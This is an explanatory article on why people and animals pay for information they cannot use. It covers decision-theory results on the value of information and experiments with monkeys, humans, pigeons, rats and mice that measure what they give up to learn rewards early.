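# Why animals and people value information they cannot use, and what this suggests about trained AI

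## What is information worth when it cannot change the outcome?

Non-instrumental information is information that cannot improve any choice still open to the person or animal receiving it. For example, once a lottery has been drawn, a ticket-holder will collect the same prize, or nothing, whether she hears the result tonight or tomorrow. In standard decision theory, such news has zero value.

People and many animals behave as if information were worth something even when it cannot change the outcome. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which humans, monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings chose to learn early what reward was coming, although they could not use the knowledge and often had to give up some reward to get it. Psychologists have known of the effect for about 75 years. Economists found something similar independently, and neuroscientists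 more recently found brain cells that respond to both expected water and expected information. The three groups have not agreed on an explanation. Engineers who train AI agents by reward face a related question, because they have to decide whether to reward information gathering itself.

### Putting a price on a signal

The instrumental value of information is the gain in expected outcome from being able to choose differently once the information is known. To compute it, take the expected value of the best action chosen after the signal, averaged over the signals that might arrive, and subtract the value of the best action chosen without it:

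$$\text{Value} = \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_s P(s\mid e)\,U(a,s)\;-\;\max_a \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, *a* is an available action, *e* is a possible signal, and *U(a,s)* is the utility of taking action *a* in state *s*.

Suppose the probability of rain is 0.5, carrying an umbrella costs 1 and getting wet costs 4. Without a forecast, carrying the umbrella always costs 1 and leaving it at home costs 2 on average, so it is better to carry it. With a perfect forecast, you would carry it only on wet days, at an average cost of 0.5. The forecast is therefore worth 0.5, and nobody should pay more than that for it. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* gives the example of a clairvoyant who charges 100 dollars to reveal whether stock prices will rise. She is worth consulting only if acting on the tip is expected to bring in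 more than her fee.

A less reliable forecast is worth less, and its value reaches zero well before it becomes pure noise. If a forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, the chance of rain after it predicts a dry day is 0.2. The expected loss from going without the umbrella is then 0.8, slightly less than the loss of 1 from carrying it, so the forecast is worth 0.1. If the forecast is right only 70 per cent of the time, the chance of rain after a "dry" forecast is 0.3 and the expected loss from going without is 1.2, so a sensible person carries the umbrella whatever the forecast. The forecast still provides information about the weather, but its instrumental value is zero because no result would change what anyone does.

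With the lottery there is nothing left to decide, so the two terms of the formula are identical and the news has no instrumental value. That result depends on the available choices as well as the news. If the news let the winner hand in her notice a day earlier, it would have instrumental value. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) defines the value of information relative to a decision problem, meaning a set of actions and their utilities, and a second, separate decision that depends on the same facts can only add to that value.

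### Why an ideal chooser never minds knowing

On this definition free information can be useless but it cannot do harm. The best-known proof is a three-page note of 1967 by the statistician I. J. Good. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs Good's answer. Write *f(a,e)* for the expected utility of action *a* given result *e*, multiplied by the probability of that result. Someone who looks first can pick the best action separately for each result. Someone who does not look has to pick one action for all of them. The claim is then that

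$$\sum_e \max_a f(a,e)\;\geq\;\max_a \sum_e f(a,e)$$

This holds because a person who has seen the result can always do what she would have done without it. The two sides are equal only when a single action is best whatever the result. Torsell finds forerunners of Good's argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

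Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, presents the proof as a graph, which suits the umbrella example well. The graph shows the expected utility of the best action against the probability of rain. The line falls from 0 to −1 as the probability rises to 0.25, then stays flat because carrying the umbrella is the better choice. A signal moves the chooser's belief from 0.5 to one of two points that average 0.5. If the bend lies between those points, the average of the line's heights there is greater than its height at 0.5, and the difference is the value of the signal. The 80 per cent forecast moves belief to 0.2 or 0.8, on either side of the bend, so it has value. The 70 per cent forecast moves belief to 0.3 or 0.7, both on the flat stretch, so it has none. If only one action is available, the whole graph is a straight line and no signal has any value, however accurate it is.

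David Blackwell had already proved a more general result. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) asked when one source of information is better than another for every decision-maker, whatever the stakes. The modern statement of his answer, as given by Tamuz (2026) in *The Value and Cost of Information*, uses the notion of garbling. One signal is a garbling of another if a person could produce it by adding noise to the other, without knowing anything more about the world. The 80 per cent forecast is a garbling of the perfect one, because reversing the perfect forecast at random one time in five produces it. Blackwell's theorem is that one signal is at least as valuable as a second in every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. In 1951 he had the full equivalence only for two possible states. Others extended it to experiments with finitely many outcomes,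 and Blackwell (1953) removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*. A blank signal is a garbling of every signal, so no signal can be worth less than having no signal, which gives Good's conclusion as a special case.

These results assume that the information is free, that looking does not disturb the thing observed, and that the chooser expects to revise her beliefs by Bayes's rule and then act on them sensibly. As an example of disturbance, Skyrms mentions a film comedy in which a man checks that a match is dry by striking it, which uses it up. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds that the guarantee fails in games, where one's own actions can alter the probabilities of the states and extra information can lower expected utility. None of these caveats seems to matter much in experiments where a monkey is alone with a screen and a water spout.

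When no action depends on a signal, an ideal chooser is indifferent to it. A person who accepts useless news every time it is free therefore makes no mistake, but the theory doesn't explain why she would always accept it, or why animals of several species tend to do the same. An ideal chooser would refuse the news if it had any price at all, yet *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* reports that people in one task were willing to pay about 17 per cent of the average expected reward for it.

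### The standard task

Most of the evidence comes from variants of a single experiment. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) ran it with two rhesus macaques.

1. Two coloured targets appeared on a screen, and the monkey chose one by moving its eyes to it.
2. A cue followed. After one target (the Info option) the shape of the cue showed whether the coming water reward would be big or small. After the other (the NoInfo option) the shape was random and meant nothing.
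3. The monkey waited a few seconds.
4. The water arrived. Big and small rewards were equally likely, whichever target the monkey had picked.

The experimenters included some trials with only one target, so that the monkeys stayed familiar with both. After a few days of training, one monkey chose the Info option about 80 per cent of the time and the other chose it nearly always.

Choosing the informative target got the monkeys no extra water, and they completed more than 98 per cent of trials with either target. But knowing what was coming might have let them get their mouths ready and enjoy the water more, which would give the cue instrumental value. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka therefore built a second version in which another cue, always informative, appeared on every trial well before the water. Both options now left time to prepare, so the monkeys were choosing only whether to know at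 once or somewhat later. They preferred to know at once, and when the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched colours too. This rules out simple physical preparation fairly well, but it doesn't show what the monkeys like about the early cue.

In experiments with birds and rodents, the animal chooses by pecking or pressing a lever, and the outcome is usually food or no food. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* describes the usual design. Immediately after the choice, the Info option gives one signal if food is coming and another if it isn't, while the NoInfo option leaves the animal uncertain until the delay is over. Experimenters often make the Info option yield less food, which is why the task is also called "paradoxical choice" or "suboptimal choice".

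### Pigeons on pedals, economists on timing

The task comes from work on observing responses, which are actions that only produce a signal of what is coming. According to the biographical review *Observing ben wyckoff*, L. Benjamin Wyckoff developed the procedure as a graduate student at Indiana University under B. F. Skinner and C. J. Burke, and published on it in 1952. *The Wyckoff observing response* (Hirota, 1972) used the same arrangement. A pigeon pecks a lit key that looks the same throughout, though in some periods a peck earns food once a fixed time has passed and in others pecking earns nothing. If the pigeon steps on a pedal, the key looks different in each kind of period, but the pedal doesn't affect when food is available.

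Even so, such a signal may be useful, since a pigeon that knows no food is coming can stop pecking. The problem is clearer in a more recent task for rats, which *Role of the medial prefrontal cortex and nucleus accumbens* describes. Pressing an extra lever turns on a light above whichever of two other levers currently delivers a reward. This does "not alter the availability of primary reinforcement", as the definition requires, but a rat that knows which lever is rewarded wastes fewer presses, so the information has instrumental value. Prokasy's 1956 paper came closer to the present question. It is about observing responses acquired, in the words of its title, "in the absence of differential external reinforcement", that is, with no extra reward for observing. Later choice tasks have kept that condition or made it harsher.

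Economists and psychologists reached related ideas independently. The economists started from preferences over gambles. Ordinary expected utility theory ranks gambles by their final outcomes and probabilities, so when the uncertainty resolves doesn't matter. In 1978, David Kreps and Evan Porteus published a theory in which the timing can matter in itself. Later experiments, which Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka cite, found that people often prefer to know sooner.

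Many recent papers call the preference curiosity, a word without an agreed definition. Ajuwon and colleagues distinguish a drive to explore novel objects from a motivation to reduce uncertainty by acquiring information that has no instrumental use. Research on the choice task concerns the second. Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, gave Japanese macaques a touchscreen game without rewards and found a bias towards events of intermediate uncertainty, which differs from wanting uncertainty gone as soon as possible. Ajuwon and colleagues stress that researchers still dispute whether curiosity motivates the choice of the Info option.

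### What a simple reward learner would do

Much of the later argument uses the language of reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns from reward which actions to take. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (often zero) and moves to a new state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less.

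Temporal-difference learning is a method for estimating these values without waiting for the end of the trial. The learner compares what it expected a moment ago with what it has just received plus what it expects now:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *V(s)* is the value of the previous state, *V(s′)* is the value of the new one, and *γ* is a number no greater than 1 that discounts the future. The difference *δ* is the reward prediction error. The learner raises its estimate for the previous state a little if *δ* is positive and lowers it if *δ* is negative. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka summarise earlier findings that the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrain closely resembles *δ*. These neurons fire a burst when things turn out better than expected, respond little when things turn out as expected, and briefly fall silent or nearly silent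 when things turn out worse.

Suppose such a learner faces the standard task, with the big reward counted as 1, the small one as 0, and no discounting. The expected reward after either choice is 0.5. In the Info option, the cue raises that expectation to 1 or lowers it to 0, an error of +0.5 or −0.5, and the water then produces no further error. In the NoInfo option, the cue produces no error, and the same +0.5 or −0.5 arrives with the water. The errors average to zero either way, so the learner ends up valuing both options at 0.5. Like Good's ideal chooser, a plain temporal-difference learner has no preference between the options, and something must be added to the model to produce one.

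One possible addition involves the cue for the big reward in the example. That cue has become a conditioned reinforcer, a signal that is rewarding because reward has followed it. In the calculation, the bad cue takes away exactly as much value as the good cue adds. If the good cue counted for more, the learner would come to prefer the Info option without valuing knowledge itself.

A problem is partially observable when the agent's observations do not tell it everything about the state it is in. A monkey waiting after an uninformative cue is in this position because it cannot tell whether the coming reward is big or small. In most partially observable problems the agent has to act on its beliefs or its memory of what it has seen, and an action that reveals the hidden state can be very valuable because later choices depend on that state. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from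 One Quantity* (2026) proves a version of the no-harm result for an agent that bases its action on some of its past observations. Giving the agent more of those observations never lowers the expected value of acting optimally on the ones it has. In the standard task no later choice depends on the hidden state, so the gain from revealing it is exactly zero.

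## How much do monkeys and people pay to know early?

In standard decision theory, information that can't be used has no value, so whatever a monkey or a person gives up for it measures value the theory leaves out. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka found that one macaque chose the informative cue about 80 per cent of the time and the other nearly 100, but these rates don't measure how much the cue was worth to the monkeys, because they got the same water either way. An animal with a slight preference for the cue will choose it every time if it never makes mistakes, while one with a strong preference may choose it only 80 per cent of the time because it gets distracted. To measure how much an animal values the cue, the experimenter has to make the animal give something up for it.

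### Could the cue improve the drink?

How much an animal gives up for an early cue means little unless the cue is truly useless to it. A monkey might use the cue, for instance, by tensing its cheek muscles before a big drink so that it can swish the water around more pleasurably. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka cite a 1955 paper by Perkins for this idea.

In the second task, a later cue was informative on every trial, so the monkeys had time to prepare whichever target they chose. Both still preferred the early cue about as strongly as in the first task. If preparation were all that mattered, they should have ended up choosing each target about half the time.

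A liking for one colour or one side of the screen can't explain the monkeys' choices. The experimenters had taken the two colours from a pilot experiment in which each had the opposite meaning, so at first the monkeys chose the early cue less than half the time. Over the following sessions, before the later swap, they switched to the newly informative colour. The targets also changed sides at random. Two animals are too few to show how much macaques differ from one another.

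### A price in water

In *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015) found that monkeys reliably gave up water to learn early whether they had won a gamble. The monkeys played a video game in which the height of a coloured column showed how much water they could win. After some gambles they found out the result at once, and after others they had to wait, but the water arrived at the same moment either way. Hayden compared the first kind of gamble to a scratch card and the second to a lottery ticket whose drawing comes after the evening news.

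*Curious monkeys share our thirst for knowledge* (2015), the University of Rochester's press release for this study, describes the sacrifice as a surprisingly large portion of the prize. It reports that monkeys would take the gamble with early news even when its winnings were "up to 25 percent less" than those of the gamble that made them wait. Blanchard described this as the amount of water the monkeys would give up for the information.

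The "up to 25 per cent" figure is a maximum, and the average amount a monkey gave up over all the gambles it saw could be well below that. The figure therefore shouldn't be compared with averages from other experiments as if it were an average too.

The monkeys also preferred early information more strongly when the columns were taller. They may value information more when the average reward is higher, or when the possible rewards are further apart. If a losing gamble always gives the same small amount, a taller column increases both the average and the gap, so this result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

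### Coins for people, juice for monkeys

The most detailed estimates of what monkeys and people will give up to know early come from *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, a 2024 study in which Ethan Bromberg-Martin and five colleagues gave nearly the same task to 565 people and four monkeys.

Each person chose between two offers on a screen. An offer consisted of four stacks of one-cent coins, and the computer drew one stack at random and added it to the person's winnings. The colour of the offer marked it as Info or NoInfo, and the cue after an Info choice showed which stack the computer had drawn. The researchers assigned the colours at random for each person and swapped them halfway through the session, so that a preference for one colour would cancel out. They also told each person that the information could not help them change the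 result.

The monkeys' task used bars instead of coins and textures instead of colours. The monkeys chose with their eyes and drank juice at the end of every trial, whereas people received their money in one sum after the experiment. To deal with the preparation problem, the monkeys' task revealed the outcome shortly before the juice, whichever offer they had taken. People behaved consistently in a version with a similar reveal.

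Because the stacks varied in height, the Info offer was sometimes the richer of the two and sometimes the poorer, which is what allows a price to come out of the choices. The researchers fitted an S-shaped logistic curve of this form:

$$P(\text{choose Info}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\Delta)}}$$

Here *Δ* is the expected reward of the Info offer minus that of the NoInfo offer, *b* measures how sharply choices respond to reward, and *a* measures the pull of the information. Choices split evenly when *Δ* = −*a*/*b*, so *a*/*b* is the expected reward a chooser will give up to have the cue. This ratio stays about the same when a monkey is distracted, because careless choosing shrinks *a* and *b* together.

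People chose the informative offer 69 per cent of the time. They paid an average of 1.00 cent (standard error 0.19) for the information, or 17 per cent of the offers' mean expected reward of about six cents. Animal R, the researchers' example monkey, gave up 0.048 millilitres of juice, or 16 per cent of its mean expected reward.

The figures 17 and 16 are less comparable than they look, because the first pools 565 people and the second describes one monkey out of four. Information very reliably affected the choices of all four monkeys, but this doesn't show that they all gave up the same share of their juice.

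### Paying for a cue with nothing to reveal

Some offers were safe, meaning all four stacks were the same height, so the subject knew the reward before choosing and a cue had no uncertainty to resolve. A subject who gives up reward for information because it removes uncertainty should give up none for that cue.

People paid 1.06 cents for a cue about an uncertain reward and 0.72 cents for a cue about a safe offer, where there was nothing to find out. Monkeys also paid more when the reward was uncertain. For people, the difference is 0.34 cents, or roughly 6 per cent of the mean reward. About two-thirds of what people paid for a cue about an uncertain reward therefore has nothing to do with learning the amount.

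Misunderstanding the instructions doesn't explain why people paid for cues about safe offers. In a questionnaire after the experiment, people who still paid for these cues correctly reported that the Info colour stood for informativeness, not for more coins. People who understood the colours also paid more when the outcome was more uncertain, whether or not they paid for empty cues.

The researchers suggest that people wanted an extra visual signal, or some confirmation that the money was really going into their account. Monkeys got their confirmation when the juice reached their mouths, but people had to wait for a lump sum. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact. If it is right, people paid part of the headline figure of one cent for reassurance about payment. A third of a cent is the safer estimate of what people pay only to remove uncertainty.

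### Spread or surprise?

To find out what makes information worth more, the researchers modelled the value of an offer as a weighted sum of its features. Leaving out timing, the model amounts to

$$V = w_1 M + w_2 S + I\,(w_3 + w_4 M + w_5 S)$$

where *M* is the mean reward, *S* is the uncertainty of the reward, and *I* is 1 for an Info offer and 0 for a NoInfo offer. The part in brackets is the value of the information. If *w*₄ is positive, information is worth more when the average reward is higher. If *w*₅ is positive, it is worth more when the reward is more uncertain.

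All four monkeys had a clearly positive *w*₅, while *w*₄ was positive in two, negative in one and indistinguishable from zero in the fourth. People as a group also had a strongly positive *w*₅, but few individuals showed any effect of the mean on the value of information. Yet nearly everyone cared far more about the mean than the uncertainty when valuing the reward itself, so the value of information doesn't simply follow whatever the chooser cares about most. The same held whether a person generally sought or avoided risk.

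"Uncertainty" could still mean several things. One candidate is Shannon entropy, the standard measure in information theory, which depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes. Another is the range, which is the gap between the largest and smallest outcome whatever their probabilities. The standard deviation depends on both, since it measures how far outcomes typically fall from their mean *μ*:

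$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i \qquad\qquad \text{SD}=\sqrt{\sum_i p_i\,(x_i-\mu)^2}$$

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of outcome *xᵢ*. For most gambles these measures rise and fall together, so the researchers picked two offers for which they don't. A 50/50 offer gave a big or a small reward with equal probability. A 25/50/25 offer gave the same big and small rewards a quarter of the time each, and an intermediate one half the time.

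If the small reward counts as 0, the intermediate one as 0.5 and the big one as 1, both offers have a mean of 0.5. In the 50/50 offer, every outcome lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5. The entropy is one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. In the 25/50/25 offer, half of the outcomes equal the mean, so the variance drops to 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.35. The entropy rises to 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits because there are three possible outcomes instead of two.

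| Offer | Range | Standard deviation | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50/50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 25/50/25 | 1 | 0.35 | 1.5 |

If the value of knowing early increases with entropy, subjects should want the cue more for the 25/50/25 offer than for the 50/50 offer. If it increases with range, they should want the cue equally for both, and if it increases with standard deviation, they should want it more for the 50/50 offer. Both monkeys and people wanted it more for the 50/50 offer. This preference appeared in the raw choice percentages as well as in the fitted model, and in each monkey separately. Across the whole set of choices, a model using standard deviation predicted both species' behavior better than models using range, entropy or no uncertainty measure.

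The test shows that these people and monkeys do not value information simply by the number of bits. A coin toss for 10 or 11 cents carries as much Shannon information as a coin toss for nothing or 21 cents, and has the same average payout, but they would pay more to learn the result of the second. The test does not show that brains compute the square root needed for a standard deviation. The variance and the average distance from the mean would rank the two offers in the same order, and the researchers themselves describe a measure "resembling" the standard deviation.

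It also weakens the comparison of percentages. If the price depends on the spread of the rewards and hardly on their mean, then adding five cents to every outcome would barely change the price but would lower it as a percentage of the mean reward. Figures like 16, 17 and 25 per cent therefore partly reflect which gambles the experimenters chose.

### How much earlier?

The monkeys in the 2009 study preferred knowing at once to knowing a little later, and the 2024 study measured how much the delay mattered. Three monkeys did a version of the task in which each offer included a small visual clock. The clock's segments showed how long the monkey would wait for the cue, how long after that the final reveal would come, and how long until the trial ended.

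The monkeys disliked waiting for juice, as animals generally do, so simply comparing short and long trials would mix up their preference for shorter waits with their preference for early information. The researchers wanted to isolate the effect of the cue's lead, which is the time between the cue and the moment when the monkey would have found out anyway. All three animals chose Info more often when the lead was long. Even among trials with nearly equal waits, in which the juice came between 7.3 and 7.8 seconds after the choice, the preference for Info was stronger when the cue came earlier.

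The effects of lead time and uncertainty also multiply. In both of the monkeys whose neurons the team recorded, a longer lead raised the value of information most when the reward was very uncertain. This is roughly what we would expect if monkeys give up some reward to shorten their time in doubt, and give up more per second when more is in doubt. It would also fit if they give up reward for extra seconds of looking forward to a big drink, so the timing result alone doesn't settle which of these the animal wants.

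The evidence for people is weaker. A separate group of 210 people chose between early and late access to the same informative cue. On average they valued early access, but the effect was clear in only 21 per cent of them.

### Money, muscle and heat

Other laboratories have tested what else people will give up for news of a lottery whose result is already fixed, beginning with money. People paid money in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett and colleagues, 2016) and in later studies, but *When knowledge hurts* (Bode, Sun and colleagues, 2023) points out that the sums in most such tasks are only cents. A sceptic could fairly object that people will spend that little on almost anything.

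Money has a second weakness as a measure of individual differences, because a cent matters more to some people than to others. Goh, Bennett and colleagues (2021), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information*, add that even a small charge tends to put people off sharply, so it is hard to see who wants the information more. They used physical effort instead, which puts people off more gradually.

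The 26 participants lay in a brain scanner and saw part of a set of nine red and black cards. If most of the nine were the winning colour, the participant won ten cents. The result was already fixed. To see the remaining cards early, the participant had to squeeze a hand grip at one of six levels, each a fraction of that person's maximum force. Waiting also took a squeeze, but only at the lowest level. People who declined still learned the outcome at the end of the trial, so, as with the monkeys, the extra effort only let them find out sooner.

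People did squeeze to see the hidden cards, but less often as the required force went up. They wanted to see the cards most when winning and losing were about equally likely, and least when the visible cards had already settled the result. They also wanted to see them more when they were likely to win, which suggests that some of them were looking for good news. Goh and colleagues had the same people squeeze for money in a separate task to estimate how much each person disliked the effort itself. Without that estimate, someone who disliked squeezing would look like someone who didn't care about the result.

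This design can't separate the effect of bits (entropy) from the effect of spread (standard deviation), because with a fixed prize of ten cents the two always rise and fall together. Both peak when the chance of winning is one half. As the chance rises from there to 0.9, entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.47 and standard deviation falls from 5 cents to 3.

Bode and colleagues tested whether people would accept pain, which is harder to dismiss than the loss of a cent, to know early. They attached a heat probe to the forearms of 40 volunteers and found the temperatures that each person rated as low, moderate and high pain, which averaged about 38, 42 and 46°C. On every trial, the person saw two possible amounts of points, one for each side of a coin, but didn't know which side carried which amount. If they accepted the heat, they found out. The wait was the same length and the winnings went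 into their total whether they accepted or refused.

People accepted the pain less often as it increased, but they still accepted the high level in nearly half of the trials. The experimenters had promised them at most ten Australian dollars over 96 coin tosses, or only about ten cents a toss.

Unlike in the monkey tasks, a person who refused the heat saw the coin land on red or blue but never learned how much that had won. The result therefore doesn't show how much pain people will accept just to know a few seconds sooner. Watching a meaningless coin toss may also be dull, and some people may have accepted the heat partly because they wanted something to happen. Still, willingness fell steadily as the heat increased and rose with what was at stake in the answer, which is hard to explain if boredom was the only motive.

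The coin tosses also provide an independent test of the entropy idea. Every toss was a fair one between two amounts, so the entropy was always one bit, while the gap between the amounts varied from 20 to 50 points. A wider gap clearly raised acceptance, which it should not have done if people valued the information only by its entropy. For two equally likely outcomes the standard deviation is half the gap, so this result agrees with the 2024 finding, but it can't show whether people were responding to the standard deviation or the range.

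The two studies differ on the effect of the mean reward. Bode and colleagues found that people accepted more pain for information when the average of the two amounts was higher, even after accounting for the difference between them. In the 2024 study, the mean made little difference to how much most people valued information. The tasks differ in too many ways to say why, but one obvious candidate is whether people who refused the information learned the outcome later or not at all.

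### People who don't pay

Preferences varied a lot between individuals. In the 2024 study, 69 per cent of people had a statistically reliable preference for information (by coincidence, the same figure as the share of informative choices). The rest had no reliable preference or leaned the other way. Even the few who were averse to information overall tended to mind it less when it resolved more uncertainty.

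The finer patterns are even harder to see in individual people. The price rose with uncertainty, as expected, in 60 per cent of people, but the effect was statistically reliable in only 14 per cent. That 14 per cent includes about 2 per cent of people in whom the price fell as uncertainty rose, roughly the share expected by chance. The standard-deviation result is therefore solid for the group and for each of the four monkeys, but much weaker as a prediction about any one person.

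Some of this is due to how many choices each subject made. People earned $9.29 on average, which at about six cents a choice suggests roughly 150 choices each. Someone who truly favours information 55 per cent of the time would often show no reliable preference in 150 choices. The monkeys in the timing experiment each completed between about 10,000 and 87,000 trials. They had also been trained for a long time and were working for a drink. *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* suggests such motivation as one reason why uncertainty affected the monkeys' information choices more strongly than the average person's.

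Anxious people may be more willing to accept pain or lose money for information they cannot use. In the pain experiment, people with higher anxiety scores chose information more often when it came with only mild heat, with correlations of 0.36 for current anxiety and 0.33 for lasting anxiety. The relation was not reliable at higher pain levels, and Bode and colleagues warn that 40 people are too few for firm conclusions. However, they note that an earlier and larger study by Bennett and colleagues found that anxious people and people with obsessive-compulsive traits were more likely to pay small sums for useless news. Scores on a general curiosity questionnaire did not predict who would accept the heat.

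We don't yet know whether the people who pay the most money to know early would also squeeze hardest or bear the most heat. Bode and colleagues propose offering the same people all of these options. If willingness to do one didn't predict willingness to do the others, it would be hard to say that each person places a single value on knowing.

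## Do other animals show the same preference?

Pigeons give up a much larger share of their food for an early signal than monkeys do of their juice. *Inhibition and paradoxical choice* (González and Blaisdell, 2023) describes the usual task. One option leads to food only a fifth of the time, but the bird sees one cue when food is coming and a different cue when it is not. The other option also produces one of two cues, but food follows each of them half the time, so the cues don't help the bird predict food. A bird that cared only about food would always choose the second option, because it leads to food more often.

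Over 100 choices, the informative option gives 20 × 1 + 80 × 0 = 20 portions of food, and the other gives 100 × 0.5 = 50. A pigeon that always chooses the informative option loses 30 portions, or 60 per cent of the food it could have had. It doesn't save time either, at least in the version of the task that is considered prototypical. *Rats’ performance in a suboptimal choice procedure implemented in a natural-foraging analogue* (González-Barriga and Orduña, 2024) describes that version, in which the outcome comes 10 seconds after either cue. The paper also notes that some researchers treat the task as a model of pathological gambling.

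Pigeons and starlings prefer the informative option even when it provides a fifth as much food as the alternative, according to a 2024 review by Ajuwon and colleagues. If the alternative provides 50 portions per 100 choices, a bird that always chooses the informative option gives up 40 of them.

These losses don't measure the value of information in the same way as the monkeys' 16 per cent, which came from choices between offers of many sizes. A pigeon choosing between a 20 and a 50 per cent chance of food makes the same comparison every time. If it mostly takes the informative option, and values food in proportion to the amount, the cues must be worth at least 0.3 of a portion per choice to it, which is more than the 0.2 the option itself delivers. Alternatively, the pigeon may overrate the informative option because the cue for certain food is so attractive, rather than trade food for the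 cues.

It is also unclear whether pigeons, like monkeys and people, want the signal more when the outcome is more uncertain. The review cites a study by González and colleagues that found this pattern and one by Roper and Zentall that did not.

### Rats stop paying sooner

When both options give the same amount of food, rats choose the informative one. They will also give up at least 20 per cent of the available food for it, according to *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information*, which cites experiments by Ojeda, Murphy and Kacelnik (2018) and by Cunningham and Shahan (2019). For the pigeons, whose better option gave 50 portions per 100 choices, that would be a loss of at least 10 portions.

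Ajuwon and colleagues report in their review that rats, unlike pigeons and starlings, do not keep choosing the informative option when it means giving up a large share of their food. The rats' limit presumably lies between the 20 per cent loss that rats have accepted and the 80 per cent loss that pigeons have, but it is unlikely to be one fixed number. The title of Cunningham and Shahan's paper states that rats choose the option that yields less food "when the delay to food is sufficiently long". A rat that rejects a large loss of food when the wait is short might accept it when the wait is long.

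### Mice pay in water

In *Representations of the intrinsic value of information in mouse orbitofrontal cortex* (2023), Bussell, Badman and colleagues gave thirsty mice a smell-based version of the task. After two rounds of preprints, the study appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* on 30 July 2026, according to *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice* from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute.

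A mouse began each trial by poking its nose into a central port, where an odour signalled whether it had to go left, had to go right or could choose. At either side port, it smelled a second odour and waited 10 seconds, then got water on a quarter of trials. At one side port, called Info, one odour always came before water and the other never did. At the other, called NoInfo, the odours did not predict the outcome. Mice needed five to eight weeks to learn the task.

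*Wouldn't you like to know?* (Thau, 2026) reports that mice chose the Info port 78 per cent of the time, and when the experimenters swapped the two ports, the mice switched sides too. They also entered the Info port 220 milliseconds faster on average. They started licking the spout immediately at the NoInfo port but waited for the odour at the Info port, so they evidently knew which port would give them information.

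Saving effort is a poor explanation for the mice's preference. A mouse that smelled the "no water" odour usually stopped licking and left the port, so mice may have preferred the Info port because it spared them a pointless wait there. To test this, Bussell and colleagues added a later cue that revealed the outcome two seconds ahead on every trial, much as Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka had done with monkeys. Mice now left both ports during the wait and came back if they expected water. The eight mice in this version still chose Info 81 per cent of the time.

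To measure how much mice valued the information, Bussell, Badman and colleagues varied the amount of water at the Info port. In their first preprint, *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking*, they report that the NoInfo port gave four drops and the Info port between one and six, each on half of the trials. They estimated that the information was worth 4 to 6 microlitres of water, more than half of the expected reward. The published paper also gives the figure of 4 to 6 microlitres.

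The mice's figure of more than half is hard to compare with the monkeys' 16 per cent because the gambles were different. A mouse at the NoInfo port got either four drops or nothing, so the standard deviation of its reward (two drops) was as large as the mean. The monkeys' offers included safe ones with no spread. If mice, like monkeys, give up more reward for information when the spread is larger, they would give up a larger share of the mean in this task even if they valued information no more than monkeys do. It is also unclear whether the 4 to 6 microlitres is the loss per choice. Thau describes it as the shortfall in the water dispensed, and because water came on only half of these trials, a shortfall of that size would average 2 to 3 microlitres per choice. Only six mice took part in this test.

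Six mice also did the task with different waiting times. Their preference weakened as the wait between odour and water got shorter, and in the first preprint they became indifferent at delays between 1 and 4 seconds. Monkeys too wanted the cue less when it came only slightly before the answer.

Joe Kable, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who was not involved, told Thau that mice value information "in the same way" as humans and other primates. The effect of waiting supports his claim. But these experiments varied the water and the wait, and did not test whether mice give up more for information when the outcome is more uncertain, which is the best-established feature of the preference in monkeys.

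### Information and water in the mouse brain

Researchers can watch and manipulate neurons in mice in ways that are difficult or impossible in monkeys. Bussell and colleagues used miniature microscopes to record calcium signals, which rise when a neuron is active, from 1,138 neurons in seven mice. The neurons were in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain where activity often reflects the value of an expected reward.

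About 19 per cent of the neurons responded differently at the central port depending on whether the odour led to Info or to NoInfo. Later in the trial, 21 per cent responded differently to the "water" and "no water" odours. The two sets overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

The mice learned about information and about water at different moments in the trial, so timing alone might have produced two sets of neurons. The team therefore trained mice on a version in which four odours at the central port signalled Info, NoInfo, a large drink and a small drink. A simple classifier using the neural activity distinguished Info from NoInfo trials with 69 per cent accuracy, and another distinguished large from small drinks with 65 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Neither classifier did better than guessing on the other's task.

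So this part of the mouse brain does not put information and water on a single scale of value. Blanchard and colleagues had found something similar in single neurons of monkeys. It would be safer to speak of two patterns of activity in the mice than of the "dedicated pathways" that the preprint suggests they have evolved for information and water. The recordings don't establish separate pathways, because an overlap at chance level means that the neurons are mixed together and some respond to both.

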